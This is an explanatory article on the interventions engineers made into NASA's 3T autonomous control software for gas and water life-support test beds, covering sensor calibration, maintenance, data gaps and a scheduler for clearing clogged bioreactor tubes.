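# Why engineers took back control from NASA's autonomous life-support software

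## What were the test beds, and what did the software control?

Between 1997 and 2002, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston used control software with a three-tier design, called 3T, to run two experimental life-support systems around the clock for months at a time. The gas test bed moved oxygen and carbon dioxide between a chamber where people lived and a chamber where wheat grew. The water test bed turned waste water into drinking water. The software took over most of the routine work, but people kept intervening. An intervention is any act in which a person does, suspends, changes or repairs something the software would otherwise handle.

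*Isolation* (Lane, Sauer and Feeback), a NASA volume on the chamber tests of the 1990s, uses "life support" to mean everything that gives a crew air, water, food, a tolerable temperature and a way to deal with waste. A spacecraft can carry all the supplies needed for a short flight. Apollo missions lasted less than two weeks, so the command module recycled neither oxygen nor water. A crew on the Moon or on the way to Mars would need far more than a ship can cheaply carry. Regenerative life support reduces that load by recovering usable materials from the waste of living things, such as oxygen from carbon dioxide. Machines can do this by physical and chemical means, and plants and microbes can do it biologically. Both test beds combined these approaches, so the software had to look after living things as well as pumps and valves.

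### The gas test bed

On 19 September 1997, two men and two women entered a sealed chamber about six metres across and stayed for 91 days, until 19 December. This was the last and longest of four tests in NASA's Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project. Wheat grew in a separate closed chamber, on 11.2 square metres of growing area according to Barta (2016) in *The Lunar Mars Life Support Test Project*, and produced enough oxygen for one of the four people. Physical and chemical equipment regenerated the air for the other three. *Performance of Wheat for Air Revitalization and Food Production* (1998) reports that the crop removed, on average, as much carbon dioxide as 1.1 people breathe out.

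Wheat's oxygen output varies a good deal around the average, depending on how mature the plants are. The engineers therefore harvested and replanted about a quarter of the chamber's area every 16 to 24 days. If they had planted and harvested the whole chamber at once, the oxygen supply would have collapsed after every harvest.

During part of the test, staff also burned the crew's solid waste every four days. The incinerator drew its air from an airlock and vented its exhaust there. The wheat supplied the oxygen for burning and took up carbon dioxide from the exhaust, so the incinerator competed with the crew for oxygen. *Three NASA Application Domains for Integrated Planning, Scheduling and Execution* (Kortenkamp, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 1998) explains that incineration uses oxygen much faster than people do, so someone or something has to decide when to start saving oxygen for it and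 how much to save.

The control software managed these gas transfers. It moved oxygen from the plant chamber into storage tanks, then sent it to the crew or held it for the incinerator. It also selected the source of the wheat's carbon dioxide: the crew's air, the incinerator's exhaust or a pressurised bottle. It reconfigured the system for harvests and incinerator burns. Schreckenghost, Edeen and colleagues (1998) report in *Intelligent Control of Product Gas Transfer for Air Revitalization* that it also selected among alternative control strategies as it rationed the oxygen.

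Much of this control involved set points, the values that the software was meant to maintain, such as the oxygen concentration in a chamber. A set point can be changed within a safe range. Too much oxygen creates a fire hazard, and too little harms the crew. Kortenkamp and his co-authors note that in a space as large as a crew habitat, even a slight cut in the oxygen set point frees oxygen that can be stored for other uses. Changing a set point could therefore mean deciding who or what should get the oxygen.

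Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues report in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* that the software ran continuously from 6 October to 19 December 1997. The crew had already been inside for 17 days when it started. Other life-support equipment in the test still needed human operators. Packham, the crew's commander, describes in *The Lunar-Mars Life Support Test Project* how two crew members worked with control-room staff to maintain and repair the systems inside the chamber.

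### The water test bed

Nobody lived in the water test bed. Volunteers gave urine and used its showers and hand basins, and the team added prepared solutions in place of the moisture that a crew breathes out. *Integrated Water Recovery System Test* (Campbell, Finger and colleagues, 2003), which reports on the hardware, gives the aim as producing drinkable water for at least six months with equipment designed to work in microgravity. The system appealed to NASA because it would save supplies. The water system then planned for the International Space Station needed about 3,000 pounds of filters, membranes and other consumables a year. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, who built the new system's control software, quote a projection of 250 pounds for it in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*. Their software had to handle more than 200 sensors and devices across four subsystems.

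Waste water went first to the biological water processor. Bacteria on the inner walls of eight long coils of thin tubing turned ammonia into nitrates and nitrites. Other bacteria, in a packed bed, used the oxygen in those compounds to consume organic carbon. The water circulated between the two groups through a vessel called the gas-liquid separator, where nitrogen and carbon dioxide escaped. The software mainly kept the separator about half full by adjusting the feed pump's speed. New colonies took one to two months to establish, after which they could not go more than five or six hours without fresh feed water flowing past them. The processor was designed to cut total carbon from 600 to 20 milligrams per litre, but it did not remove dissolved salts.

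The reverse osmosis subsystem removed the salts. It pulled water out of the separator and forced it at high pressure through tubular membranes that held back most of the inorganic matter. The cleaned water, called permeate, went directly to the last subsystem, and the remaining brine went to the air evaporation subsystem. A full cycle took about four and a half hours, and from time to time the software reversed the flow to clean particles off the membranes. Air drawn into the membranes at high pressure would ruin them. Because reverse osmosis took its water from the living subsystem and fed the other two, a stoppage there affected the whole chain.

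The air evaporation subsystem recovered more water from the brine. The brine soaked into a wick, and hot air blowing across the wick evaporated the water and left the salts behind. The water vapor then condensed in a tank. A wick typically lasted 45 days before the engineers had to dry it out and replace it.

The post-processing subsystem received both permeate and condensate. Beds of ion exchange resin removed the remaining traces of inorganic compounds, and ultraviolet lamps broke down the remaining organic ones. The carbon target at the outlet was below 0.5 milligrams per litre, compared with about 1.5 for ordinary tap water. If the water failed the standard, the software sent it back to the feed tank. The resin wore out with use, and if air got into the beds, staff had to repack them by hand.

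Because the bacteria grew slowly, the team started the biological processor and reverse osmosis in April 2000, while the other two subsystems were still under construction. They began testing all four in January 2001. In March 2001 they restarted the programme with smaller ion exchange beds, because the original ones lasted so long that the test would have taken too long. The test itself ended on 25 December 2001, but the system kept running until mid-April 2002 for a study of antibiotics.

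### How a command passed through 3T

Researchers first used 3T on robots, which ran for a few hours at a time. Like a robot, a life-support plant has sensors for the software to read and devices for it to drive. The planner, 3T's top layer, works out which tasks will achieve a goal and when each should start. The sequencer, the middle layer, holds a library of procedures, or stored sets of steps, and picks the one that fits the situation. The engineers called each procedure a RAP, for "reactive action package". The bottom layer consists of skills, small programs that each read a sensor or drive a device such as a valve or pump.

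Each command began with a person giving the planner a goal. In the gas test bed, the goal might concern the next burn of solid waste. The planner turned the goal into a schedule of tasks and passed each task to the sequencer when it was due. One task before a burn was to change the gas set points in the airlock.

Code that Bonasso and his co-authors published from the water test bed shows how the sequencer carries out a task. To purge brine from the reverse osmosis subsystem, for example, the sequencer looks up the procedure for starting a phase of the cycle and chooses the version for when the required phase is "purge" and the outlet valve currently points towards post-processing. That version starts the feed pump, stops the recirculation pump, and turns the outlet valve to relieve the pressure downstream. It then turns a second valve to send the brine out of the subsystem.

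The sequencer runs a small procedure each time it turns a valve. It first checks the valve's position, and if that is already correct, the procedure ends. Otherwise the sequencer activates a skill that sets one of the valve's control lines high and the rest low. It also activates an event monitor, a second kind of skill that watches the signals coming back from the valve. Three or four seconds later the valve reaches its new position, the monitor reports success, and the sequencer moves on to the next step. The sequencer stores the new state in its memory, and the result of the whole task goes from there to the planner.

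If no confirmation arrives within a time limit, the step counts as failed. The sequencer can then try another procedure or, as a last resort, put the equipment into a safe state, in which a subsystem can wait without harm until a person or the software resumes control. The planner can also make a new plan that works around the failure. Recovery depends on accurate signals and on communication between the layers. In the water test bed, each subsystem had its own processor for its skills, the sequencer ran on a workstation, and they exchanged messages over a network.

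An automatic shutdown stops equipment when a reading leaves its safe range. For example, if the pressure in one of the bacteria-lined tubes rose too high, the software stopped the water and air pumps serving that tube and issued a warning. The reverse osmosis subsystem had shutdowns for back pressure on its membranes, and the evaporation subsystem had them for overheating and loss of coolant.

The gas test bed matched the full three-layer design more closely than the water test bed did. In the gas test bed, a working planner scheduled burns, plantings and harvests around the daily movement of gases. In the water test bed, by the builders' account, the engineers running the test did most of the top layer's work themselves, deciding how the system should be configured and what each stage of the test should try. The sequencer and skills carried out those decisions. A planner would have had less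 to do there anyway, because each of the four subsystems mostly reacted to the water arriving at its inlet. The main exception was a scheduler for one cleaning job, which the builders added about halfway through the test.

### The two groups of engineers

Two groups from different divisions of the space center worked on these tests. The control engineers, from the division responsible for robotics and automation, built and maintained the software. The test engineers, from the Crew and Thermal Systems Division, ran the life-support hardware and set the tests' goals. On the water project, their colleagues included microbiologists and chemical engineers.

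The two groups wanted different things from the same equipment. Bonasso and his co-authors open their article with an exchange from the winter of 1999 that they call typical. A mechanical engineer proposes a cheap pump for the biological processor. The control engineer objects that the pump sends back no speed signal, so the software could not confirm that the pump was following commands. Engineers could infer this from pressure in the tubes, but only three to five minutes after each command. The project manager asks whether the hardware can tolerate the delay, is told that it can, and chooses the cheap pump.

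Before 3T, test engineers ran life support from a control-room console, using software that required them to watch the readings constantly and make frequent small adjustments by hand. Accounts differ on whether this took two or three eight-hour shifts a day. In *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats*, Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues (1998) say they automated the work because such constant watching would be impractical for a crew at a remote site. Their software was meant to handle normal operation and the faults its designers expected, leaving people to deal with anything exceptional or new.

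The rules of the 1997 gas test allowed monitoring and control only from the control room, and people had to stay on duty there anyway because the software did not control all the equipment. From February 2001, the manager of the water test bed allowed unattended operation, in which nobody sits at the console but engineers check in at intervals and can be called. During the water test, a control engineer on duty checked the data about every six hours, including weekends, often from a computer elsewhere. For security reasons, the engineer could not send commands from outside the laboratory, so somebody had to go in to restart a stopped subsystem.

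## How much did people still have to do, and how good are the records?

For the gas test bed, the control engineers published an estimate of how many hours a week people spent at the console. For the water test bed, they published the share of time the software ran unattended. Neither figure is a count of interventions, and both need some interpretation.

### Console hours in the gas test bed

Schreckenghost and colleagues reported in 2002 that running the gas software typically took six to eight hours of console work a week. Each burn of solid waste added six hours, and each planting and harvest added three. *Adjustable Autonomy Testbed*, a 2001 NASA briefing by Malin and Schreckenghost, gives the same hours, with a burn every four days and a harvest every 20 days.

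These figures add up to between 17.5 and 19.5 hours a week at the console while the incinerator was in use, and seven to nine hours when it was not. Routine work took six to eight hours a week, and the harvests averaged about one. Burning every four days, or 1.75 times a week, added 10.5 hours. In earlier tests, according to the 2002 article, engineers staffed the console for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. Even weeks with burns took about a sixth of that time.

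The saving was probably large, but its exact size is unknown. The 112 hours count time on duty, while the later figure estimates time spent on the work, and an engineer on an eight-hour shift does not adjust controls for eight hours. The 112-hour total is also correct only if one person worked each shift, which the papers do not state. The old total would be 168 hours if there were three shifts a day, as Bonasso and colleagues recalled. People had to staff the control room in 1997 anyway, so the engineers saved work on gas transfer but not a whole shift.

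The new total may also leave out some work. Control engineers checked the gas system three or four times a day, and it is unclear from the papers whether the six to eight hours include those checks. The engineers also revised the control strategies throughout the test, and the papers list no hours for that work.

*Human-Agent Teams for Extended Control Operations in Space* (Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, 2004) reports that the routine hours were spent calibrating sensors and archiving data logs. If that description is complete, all the published hours went to work that people could have scheduled in advance. In the weeks when burns took place, they made up more than half of the total.

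In 1998, Schreckenghost and colleagues described the aim of leaving people only exceptional or new work. Thronesbery and Schreckenghost called this approach "management by exception" in *Human Interaction Challenges for Intelligent Environmental Control Software* (1998). Yet the hours they and their colleagues later published were for recurring jobs. How long people spent on the exceptions is unknown.

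### The water test bed's 98.75%

Early in the water project, the control engineers proposed a target of 95% unattended operation, partly to get the test engineers thinking about leaving the software alone. Bonasso and colleagues reported that the software ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours, or 98.75% of the test period.

The remaining 84 hours do not match the monthly average printed beside them. Over 6,768 hours, or a little over nine months, they work out at about nine hours a month, but the article gives an average of about six. A different period would not explain the mismatch, because 1.25% of any 30-day month is nine hours. Six hours a month would mean that the software ran for about 99.2% of the time. The average may come from dividing the 84 hours by the fourteen and a half months from February 2001 to mid-April 2002, when the project allowed unattended operation. That gives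 5.8 hours a month, but the article does not show the calculation.

The two main papers also give the same percentage, 98.75%, for different periods. One period is 282 days, which fits a run from mid-March 2001 to 25 December, when the test itself ended. In their 2002 article, Schreckenghost and colleagues gave the figure for the twelve months between spring 2001 and spring 2002. The remaining 1.25% is about 110 hours over a full year, compared with 84 over 282 days. Both papers could be right only if the software happened to do equally well in the extra months.

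The two accounts also describe slightly different quantities. In the 2002 article, the software "operated continuously" for 98.75% of the time. Bonasso and colleagues wrote that it "ran unattended" for that share and called the rest downtime. Software can run continuously while someone is supervising it, and a plant can be unattended while its software is down. Some failures in the water laboratory came after the last check at around 11 pm, and staff found them the next morning. Nobody was attending the plant during those hours, but the software wasn't running it either. The percentage is therefore best read as a measure of how long the software stayed up.

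The count also leaves out the hardest stretch, because it starts in mid-March 2001, when the engineers had already been running and repairing the software for almost a year. In the spring of 2000, while only the first two subsystems were running, the project put people on watch around the clock because a power supply was failing. In January 2001, with all four subsystems in test, the project manager still wanted a member of the test team present at night and on weekends for the first two weeks.

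### Work that uptime does not show

The software could have had a perfect uptime record and still needed a good deal of human work, because the engineers designed it to keep running while people worked on the plant. For example, when a pressure sensor drifted, an engineer had to write a new conversion formula into the software, but only the subsystem with that sensor had to stop, and only for a few seconds. Before the software had a scheduler for cleaning the bacteria-lined tubes, staff came in at night and on weekends to clean them by hand. Those visits could take hours of somebody's time without adding to the 84 hours.

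The papers also do not give the length of the remote checks. There were three or four a day, or 21 to 28 a week. If each took 15 minutes, a length chosen only for illustration, the checks alone would have taken about five to seven hours a week, close to the routine console time in the gas test.

Bonasso and colleagues published a few counts. They had to halt the water system about 25 times because hardware failed, and the building lost power five or six times. Corrupted data packets disrupted the software roughly every six weeks. These counts are hard to turn into rates. The 25 halts happened "during the course of the test", which could mean one every 11 days if the test lasted 282 days, or every 19 days if it ran from January 2001 to mid-April 2002. The counts also don't show how many people responded or how long they took. The 84 hours have no published breakdown by cause.

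### The reasons people gave for stepping in

We have to rely on lists that the engineers drew up afterwards for the causes. Schreckenghost's *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* gives a short list of reasons people needed to intervene in the 1999 gas test, namely uncontrollable events and novel operations, unavailable instruments, safety, and "user-preferred tactics". She did not define the last term, which presumably covers cases where an engineer wanted the job done another way.

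The 2002 article has the fullest list of this work and draws on both test beds. It separates anomalies from recurring jobs that were hard to automate, which were calibrating sensors, reconnecting data links for each burn, copying data logs to a central computer three times a week, and tuning the control strategies. Nobody had run biological air and water recovery for so long before, so as the engineers learned, they kept suspending the automatic strategy and entering revised actions by hand. The anomalies included computer failures, network trouble and faulty data acquisition. Plants and microbes caused others, since living systems react more to their surroundings than chemical equipment does and, in the engineers' experience, surprised them more often.

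*Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) gives two reasons for people to act on the water system. Either the software had no device for the job, as with a valve that can only be turned by hand, or conditions were outside normal operation. The paper also lists broader reasons for people to deal with automation, including changing its goals, repairing it and taking advantage of opportunities.

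In a 2004 paper, Schreckenghost and colleagues listed reasons for reconfiguring equipment and software on long missions. They took some examples from the test beds, but the list concerns space operations in general, so it is weaker evidence of what happened in Houston than the earlier two.

The table below sorts all these reasons into four groups: maintenance, unforeseen events, changed goals, and faults in the software or its computers. None of the papers uses this grouping, and some entries could go in a different group.

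| Group | Schreckenghost, 1999: gas test bed | Schreckenghost and colleagues, 2002: both test beds | Martin and colleagues, 2004: mainly the water test bed | Schreckenghost and colleagues, 2004: long missions in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Unavailable instruments | Calibrating sensors; reconnecting data links; copying logs | Jobs for which the software has no device; repairing hardware | Working around worn or broken equipment |
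| Unforeseen events | Uncontrollable events and novel operations | Surprising behaviour of plants and microbes | Circumstances outside normal operation; anomalies | Anomalies |
| Changed goals or methods | User-preferred tactics | Tuning the control strategies | Changing goals; taking opportunities | New mission phases and objectives; lessons learned |
| Software and computer faults | None listed | Failed computers; network trouble; faulty data acquisition | Repairing software | Software errors; degraded networks and computers |
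| Outside the four groups | Safety | Human safety, as a reason to suspend control | Supervising the software | None |

Safety does not fit because it can apply alongside any of the other reasons. The software must not inject carbon dioxide while somebody is in the plant chamber, whether they are there to harvest wheat or mend a pump. Martin and colleagues' first reason is similarly awkward because it describes how someone had to do a job, not why the job came up. Both a planned filter change and an emergency repair may require manual work.

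Tuning is harder to classify. It appears under changed goals because the engineers were revising how they wanted the plant to run. It could equally count as a response to unforeseen events, since they revised the strategies after the plant behaved in ways they had not predicted.

A single incident can also fit more than one group. During the gas test, the engineers found a flow controller installed with its signals reversed, and they wrote a procedure that allowed for the reversal instead of reinstalling the device. The fault was in the hardware, nobody had expected it, and the fix was a change to the software, so people sorting incidents by cause could reasonably put this one in any of three groups.

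### A narrative record

None of the papers from 1999, 2002 and 2004 contains a log of interventions or a tally by cause, and neither does Bonasso and colleagues' long article on the water test, apart from the scattered counts above. The published record consists of stories, examples and lists that the engineers put together from experience. It can show that a particular kind of intervention took place, and often how it worked, but not what proportion of interventions came from maintenance or from software faults, or whether the total fell as the tests went on.

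The lists agree fairly well, but they are not four separate observations. Debra Schreckenghost wrote or co-wrote all four papers in the table, and Bonasso co-wrote three of them, so the agreement shows that the same small group kept a consistent view of its own work.

These authors were also designing software to make intervention easier. In 1999 Schreckenghost followed her four reasons with a list of features that supported manual control. The 2002 article describes anomalies and then ways to suspend parts of the automation. Martin and colleagues gave their two reasons while introducing a system for authorising human commands. The lists served as design requirements, so they were more likely to include causes that a new feature could address than causes that nobody could do much about.

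No outsider checked how the incidents were classified. In a study meant to measure causes, two people would normally classify each incident separately under written rules and then compare their answers, but these papers don't report any such process. They also don't define what counts as one intervention. The failing power supply in 2000, for example, led to repeated restarts, weeks of manual operation and round-the-clock monitoring, which could be counted as one intervention or several dozen.

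Bonasso and colleagues admitted that at first neither they nor the water team had enough experience to tell whether many intermittent problems came from software or hardware. This became easier after about six months. Any count of causes from the first half of the test would have included their mistakes.

Their article does deserve some trust on the failures themselves. They called the control system "a resounding success", as developers might be expected to, but they also described dead bacterial colonies, ruined membranes and memory leaks in all the software they had written for the laboratory. Developers have little reason to invent embarrassing failures of their own system, so these accounts are good evidence that the failures occurred. They are weaker evidence of how common such failures were, because dramatic incidents are easier to remember and more worth writing up than a routine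 calibration.

Better data may have existed. Bonasso and colleagues offered the control code and the data logs for the entire water test to anyone interested. They listed several research projects that used the data for tasks such as fault diagnosis and visualisation, but none of the aims they described was to count human interventions.

Such a count would have been incomplete in any case. The logs normally recorded the plant's readings every five minutes, so they often missed a membrane cleaning, which lasted no more than four. The engineers eventually wrote a detector just for that event. Manual work was even harder to trace because, as Martin and colleagues pointed out, manually operated devices do not usually have sensors that report to a computer. Turning a valve by hand might therefore leave no record, though a command given through the software could. During the water test, the control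 team commonly told one another about manual work by telephone and email.

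## Why did maintaining the hardware require people to step in?

Much of the manual work that left little trace in the logs was routine upkeep. Sensors lost accuracy, filters filled up, and salt built up on the evaporator's wick. The engineers expected all this but still found upkeep hard to automate, mainly because most jobs had to be done by hand and nobody had a reliable way to calculate when some of them were due.

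In their 2002 article, Schreckenghost and colleagues gave both reasons for sensor calibration. Calibration is hard to time partly because the software receives only the sensor's reading. If an oxygen reading rises slowly over several weeks, either the chamber holds more oxygen or the analyser has drifted, and the reading alone doesn't show which. Somebody has to check the sensor against a known standard, which is already much of the work of calibrating it. A fixed timetable would remove the need to detect drift, but it would mean calibrating some sensors too early and others too late.

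### Calibrating the oxygen analyser

Calibrating a sensor could upset the plant if the software kept using that sensor during calibration. Schreckenghost and colleagues explained in 2004 how this would happen with an oxygen analyser. They described it as an error to avoid and did not report that it had happened in either test.

In normal operation, the analyser measures the oxygen in the chamber. If the reading is above the set point, the software starts a concentrator, which draws oxygen out of the chamber's air. The oxygen level falls, the reading falls with it, and the software stops the concentrator.

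During calibration, the analyser sends high readings. The 2004 paper does not explain why, but engineers usually calibrate a gas analyser by feeding it samples of known composition, and an oxygen-rich sample would produce high readings. If those readings still reach the control software, it starts removing oxygen from the chamber even though there is no excess. The real level drops, but the reading stays high because it no longer comes from the chamber. The software therefore keeps removing oxygen, and the level falls below what is acceptable.

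Suppose the set point is 21% and the calibration sample contains 25% oxygen. The chamber's oxygen level could fall to 18% and the analyser would still read 25%, even with the sensor and the software both working as designed.

The remedy is to take the sensor offline first, so that its readings cannot trigger any action. According to the 2002 article, either a person or the software could do this while automatic control continued. Schreckenghost had already listed the feature in 1999 as important for life support, for repairs as well as calibration. Her list also included a way for people to choose which instrument the software should prefer. That could keep a control loop running if a second sensor measured the same quantity, though she gave no example of this use.

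### Recalibration in the water test bed

In the water test bed, the engineers also had to correct the software's interpretation of its sensors. A pressure sensor does not send the computer a pressure. It sends a voltage, which a circuit board converts into a whole number called a count. The skills then used a linear equation to turn the count into physical units:

physical value = slope × count + offset

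For example, a sensor might give 400 counts at zero pressure and 2,400 counts at 100 kilopascals. The slope is 100 divided by 2,000, or 0.05 kilopascals per count, and the offset is −20 kilopascals. Months later, it gives 440 counts at zero and 2,440 at 100 kilopascals. The old equation now makes every pressure look 2 kilopascals too high, which could trigger an automatic shutdown too early. To correct it, an engineer measures the two points again and changes the offset to −22. If the sensor's sensitivity has also changed, the engineer has to update the slope.

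Bonasso and colleagues used such equations for variable commands as well as readings, so a pump could run at the wrong speed even when the software had commanded the right one.

The engineers could change set points and warning levels while the plant was running. They could also put a revised procedure into the sequencer's library, where it took effect the next time the sequencer used it. Conversion equations were harder to change because they were part of the skills, which were compiled programs. An engineer had to write in the new equation, recompile the skill and restart it.

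Each subsystem had its own set of skills, so the restart interrupted only that subsystem, for the few seconds the skills took to reconnect to the message server. If a single program had handled all 200 or so sensors and devices, every recalibration would have interrupted the whole plant.

### Wicks, filters and membranes

The evaporator's wick was a simpler case, because a sensor showed when it was spent. Dissolved salts conduct electricity, so the engineers could judge the wick's condition from the conductivity of the condensed water. Replacing the wick about every 45 days would have meant about six changes in a 282-day test. Conductivity at the outlet of the post-processing subsystem similarly showed when the ion exchange resin was used up. A person still had to do the maintenance in both cases.

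The 2002 article lists filter replacement among the normal manual activities of the tests. Schreckenghost and colleagues noted in 2004 that planning software for space missions can treat filters and lubricants as supplies, so it could reserve a filter and schedule a time to fit it. The software would also need to detect when the job was finished. They suggested three kinds of evidence: a sensor reading, such as one showing that a valve is closed; the person's movement to the work site; or a direct request for confirmation.

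Maintenance also took operating time. The water team planned five test configurations, two of which ran the plant for only 18 hours a day to leave six hours for maintenance, Bonasso and colleagues explain. Treating a full day's water in 18 hours means working a third faster, and the biological processor and reverse osmosis had to run at a higher rate in these configurations.

The software could clean the reverse osmosis membranes itself, but people had to work out how often. At first it cleaned them after every eight cycles, or 36 hours of processing. The engineers noticed that the water tended to get worse over the last two cycles, which suggested cleaning more often. After more than a week and a half of experiments, they settled on every four cycles. A new membrane or a different test configuration could change the best interval, so they sometimes had to find a new one after only a month.

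When the staff took a subsystem out of service, for instance to change the wick, they could record this in the user interface. The software for the neighbouring subsystems then changed the route of the water:

- With the evaporator out of service, brine from reverse osmosis went to an overflow tank. Once the evaporator was working again, the software pumped the brine back into its reservoir.
- With post-processing out of service, reverse osmosis and the evaporator sent their water back to the feed tank or to the drain, depending on the needs of the test.

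These routes let the rest of the plant keep working during the repair. Bonasso and his co-authors describe no such route around reverse osmosis, and an unplanned stop there eventually left every subsystem on standby.

The extra connections made the procedures more complicated. The procedure for managing the evaporator's condensate originally needed only two methods, each for a different state of the plant. To connect the evaporator to the other subsystems, the engineers had to add five more methods and rewrite the original two.

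By 2002, the designers were treating manual maintenance as a permanent part of the work. In *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues (2002) describe filter replacement and sensor calibration as "standard manual procedures" and propose software to help a crew decide how far to reduce automatic control for each job.

### Data links and a reversed flow controller

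Some of the recurring jobs in the gas test bed were computer work rather than physical work. Staff shut down the incinerator's control software between burns, so before each burn they had to restart it and reconfigure the data interfaces to get readings. The computers that held the control logs had custom connections to the central archive, so staff transferred the logs manually three times a week, which comes to about 30 transfers over the 74 days that the gas software ran.

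A program could in principle have done both jobs, but the mixture of systems seems to have made this difficult. Bonasso and colleagues recalled that in the early tests they had to connect 3T to existing software and hardware. For the water test bed, they could build the control system from the circuit boards up.

In 1998, Schreckenghost and colleagues wrote that 3T "easily integrated with heterogeneous data systems". The later account of manual restarts and transfers does not contradict this outright, since a link can work well once somebody has set it up, but it does show that the integration involved some recurring work that the 1998 description left out.

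The reversed flow controller was another problem caused by how people had assembled the equipment. Schreckenghost and colleagues explain that 1 meant no flow and 0 meant flow on this device. If the software had used the opposite convention, a command to start the flow would have stopped it.

Working around the reversal in software was sensible for such a short test, but it would need care in a permanent system. If a technician later fitted a correctly wired replacement, the special procedure would send it the wrong signal until somebody changed the software.

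### Gradual wear

Over twelve months of running the water test bed, Bonasso and colleagues saw pressure sensors, flow meters, a dew point sensor, the evaporator's blower and the main reverse osmosis feed pump slowly deteriorate. The pump's eventual failure was easy to recognise because it stopped the test. Problems with the other devices were harder to diagnose because their symptoms often came and went.

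Software faults can also cause intermittent problems. The engineers had few tools for catching these problems, so each time they added code to trace what the software was doing and studied the results, which took a lot of time.

One kind of wear, which they called "activation drift", could look like a software fault. The oxygen concentrator in the post-processing subsystem took about a minute and a half to come up to speed, and the evaporator's heaters needed five minutes to heat the air. As the equipment aged, some devices took several seconds longer and could miss the sequencer's time limit. The step then failed even though the device was about to start normally.

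The engineers learned to recognise the pattern and saw that the controls would need new waiting times as the equipment aged. They could not have set very long waiting times from the start, because the software would then have been slower to detect a device that had really broken.

Wear in one subsystem could also appear as a problem in another. As the wicks and membranes aged, the post-processing subsystem recorded high carbon levels more often and for longer. Schreckenghost and colleagues warned in 2004 that trends are hard to interpret conclusively when systems affect one another. They also noted that gradual change can come from new parts wearing in as well as from filters wearing out.

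Slow changes are harder to notice when a system runs unattended. Bonasso and colleagues found some of them almost imperceptible without a long record of past readings. They expected crews who rarely watched a life-support system to be less familiar with its normal values, and a full system to have too many instruments for people to track unaided. They thought machine learning would be necessary to help find these changes.

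## What happened when the plant or the test's goals changed in ways the software did not expect?

Wear changed the plant gradually, and the engineers could often correct for it with a new conversion equation or a longer waiting time. Such adjustments were not enough when the procedure itself no longer suited the plant or no longer did what people wanted. Every stored procedure depends on assumptions about how the equipment and organisms will behave and the purpose of running them. During the two tests, wheat and bacteria behaved in ways nobody had planned for, and the engineers changed their goals for the plant several times.

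### The lost wheat

Nutrient leaching destroyed some of the wheat in the gas test bed, according to a single clause in a 2002 article by Schreckenghost and colleagues. In response, staff planted extra wheat and adjusted the nutrient balance by hand. The article does not give the date, the number of plants lost or the way the nutrients leached out.

Planting in stages may have contributed to the losses. According to *Performance of Wheat for Air Revitalization and Food Production*, the staged crop needed closer management of its nutrient solution than a single batch would have, presumably because plants of different ages have different needs. The engineers had staged the planting to steady the oxygen supply, but this may have made the wheat harder to feed. Despite the losses, the crop yielded more than 34 kilograms of grain over the test.

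The gas software could not have made this repair because, as Schreckenghost and colleagues explained in 2004, it controlled only the carbon dioxide and oxygen equipment in the plant chamber. With fewer plants, it could have adjusted how it stored and distributed the smaller supply of oxygen, but it could not add nutrients or sow seed.

Software could at least monitor nutrients. Bonasso and colleagues recall that in 1995 their first life-support system monitored, and issued warnings about, the climate and nutrients of a wheat crop that supplied one man with oxygen for 15 days. A similar warning in 1997 might have saved some plants, but someone would still have had to correct the nutrient solution.

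### How the tubes clogged

The biological processor in the water test bed caused a longer-lasting problem because the film of bacteria inside its eight coiled tubes kept growing. *Membrane Bioreactor for the Treatment of Simulated Wastewater* (Morse, Jackson and colleagues, 2002) gives the inside diameter of the tubes as an eighth of an inch, or about three millimetres. A film one millimetre thick would leave only about a seventh of the cross-section open.

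As the film in a tube thickened, it left less room for water and air, and the pressure rose. If nobody cleared the tube, it clogged, and more water flowed through the remaining tubes. This raised their pressure and could tear healthy film off their walls. The processor as a whole then converted less ammonia.

The automatic shutdown for high tube pressure could limit the pressure by stopping the tube's pumps, but it could not remove the film. Staff removed it by raising the tube's airflow to its maximum for several minutes, until a layer came away and the pressure returned to normal. The engineers called this "sloughing".

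The tubes needed clearing more often as the bacterial colonies matured, so staff began coming in at night and on weekends. Bonasso and colleagues report that several times somebody forgot a tube or reached it late and it clogged, and the staff soon could not keep up.

### The hourly rule

About halfway through the test, the engineer responsible for the biological processor asked the control team whether 3T's top layer could take over the job. The control engineers wrote a scheduler that did the following once an hour:

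1. Read the pressure in each tube and compare it with the maximum allowed for that tube.
2. Sort the tubes by the difference between the two pressures and by the time since each tube's last clearing.
3. Run a new procedure that raises the airflow in the chosen tube for a set period.

The article does not explain how the scheduler weighed pressure against waiting time, or whether it ever cleared a tube whose pressure was below the maximum. By the end of the test it was clearing a tube every hour, which suggests that it had earlier let some hours pass without clearing one. In the example below, the scheduler therefore clears a tube only when its pressure is above the maximum, and uses waiting time to break ties. The three tubes and their figures are invented. Pressures are in kilopascals, with the difference from the maximum in brackets.

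| Invented tube | Maximum | Hours since last clearing, at 1:00 | Pressure at 1:00 | Pressure at 2:00 | Pressure at 3:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 62 (+2) | 63 (+3) | 52 (−8) |
| B | 70 | 20 | 66 (−4) | 67 (−3) | 68 (−2) |
| C | 55 | 9 | 57 (+2) | 48 (−7) | 49 (−6) |
| Tube cleared | | | C | A | None |

At 1:00, tube B has the highest pressure, but it is below its own maximum. Tubes A and C are each 2 kilopascals over theirs. Tube C has waited longer, so the scheduler clears it first. By 2:00, C has recovered and A has risen a little further, so the scheduler clears A next. At 3:00, no tube is over its maximum and the scheduler does nothing.

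Staff could change each tube's maximum pressure on the scheduler's display. If they lowered B's maximum from 70 to 65, the scheduler would clear B at its next check. The software controlled the air pump and the timing of each clearing, but staff still decided how much pressure a tube should bear.

When staff did this manually, they kept the air on until the pressure came down, but the automatic procedure ran for a fixed time. If that time was too short, the tube would still be over its maximum pressure an hour later, and the scheduler could select it again.

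The biological engineers wanted to watch the first automatic clearings, so the control team had the sequencer broadcast a message whenever one occurred. The message appeared on the display, in the log, and in an email to anyone who had subscribed.

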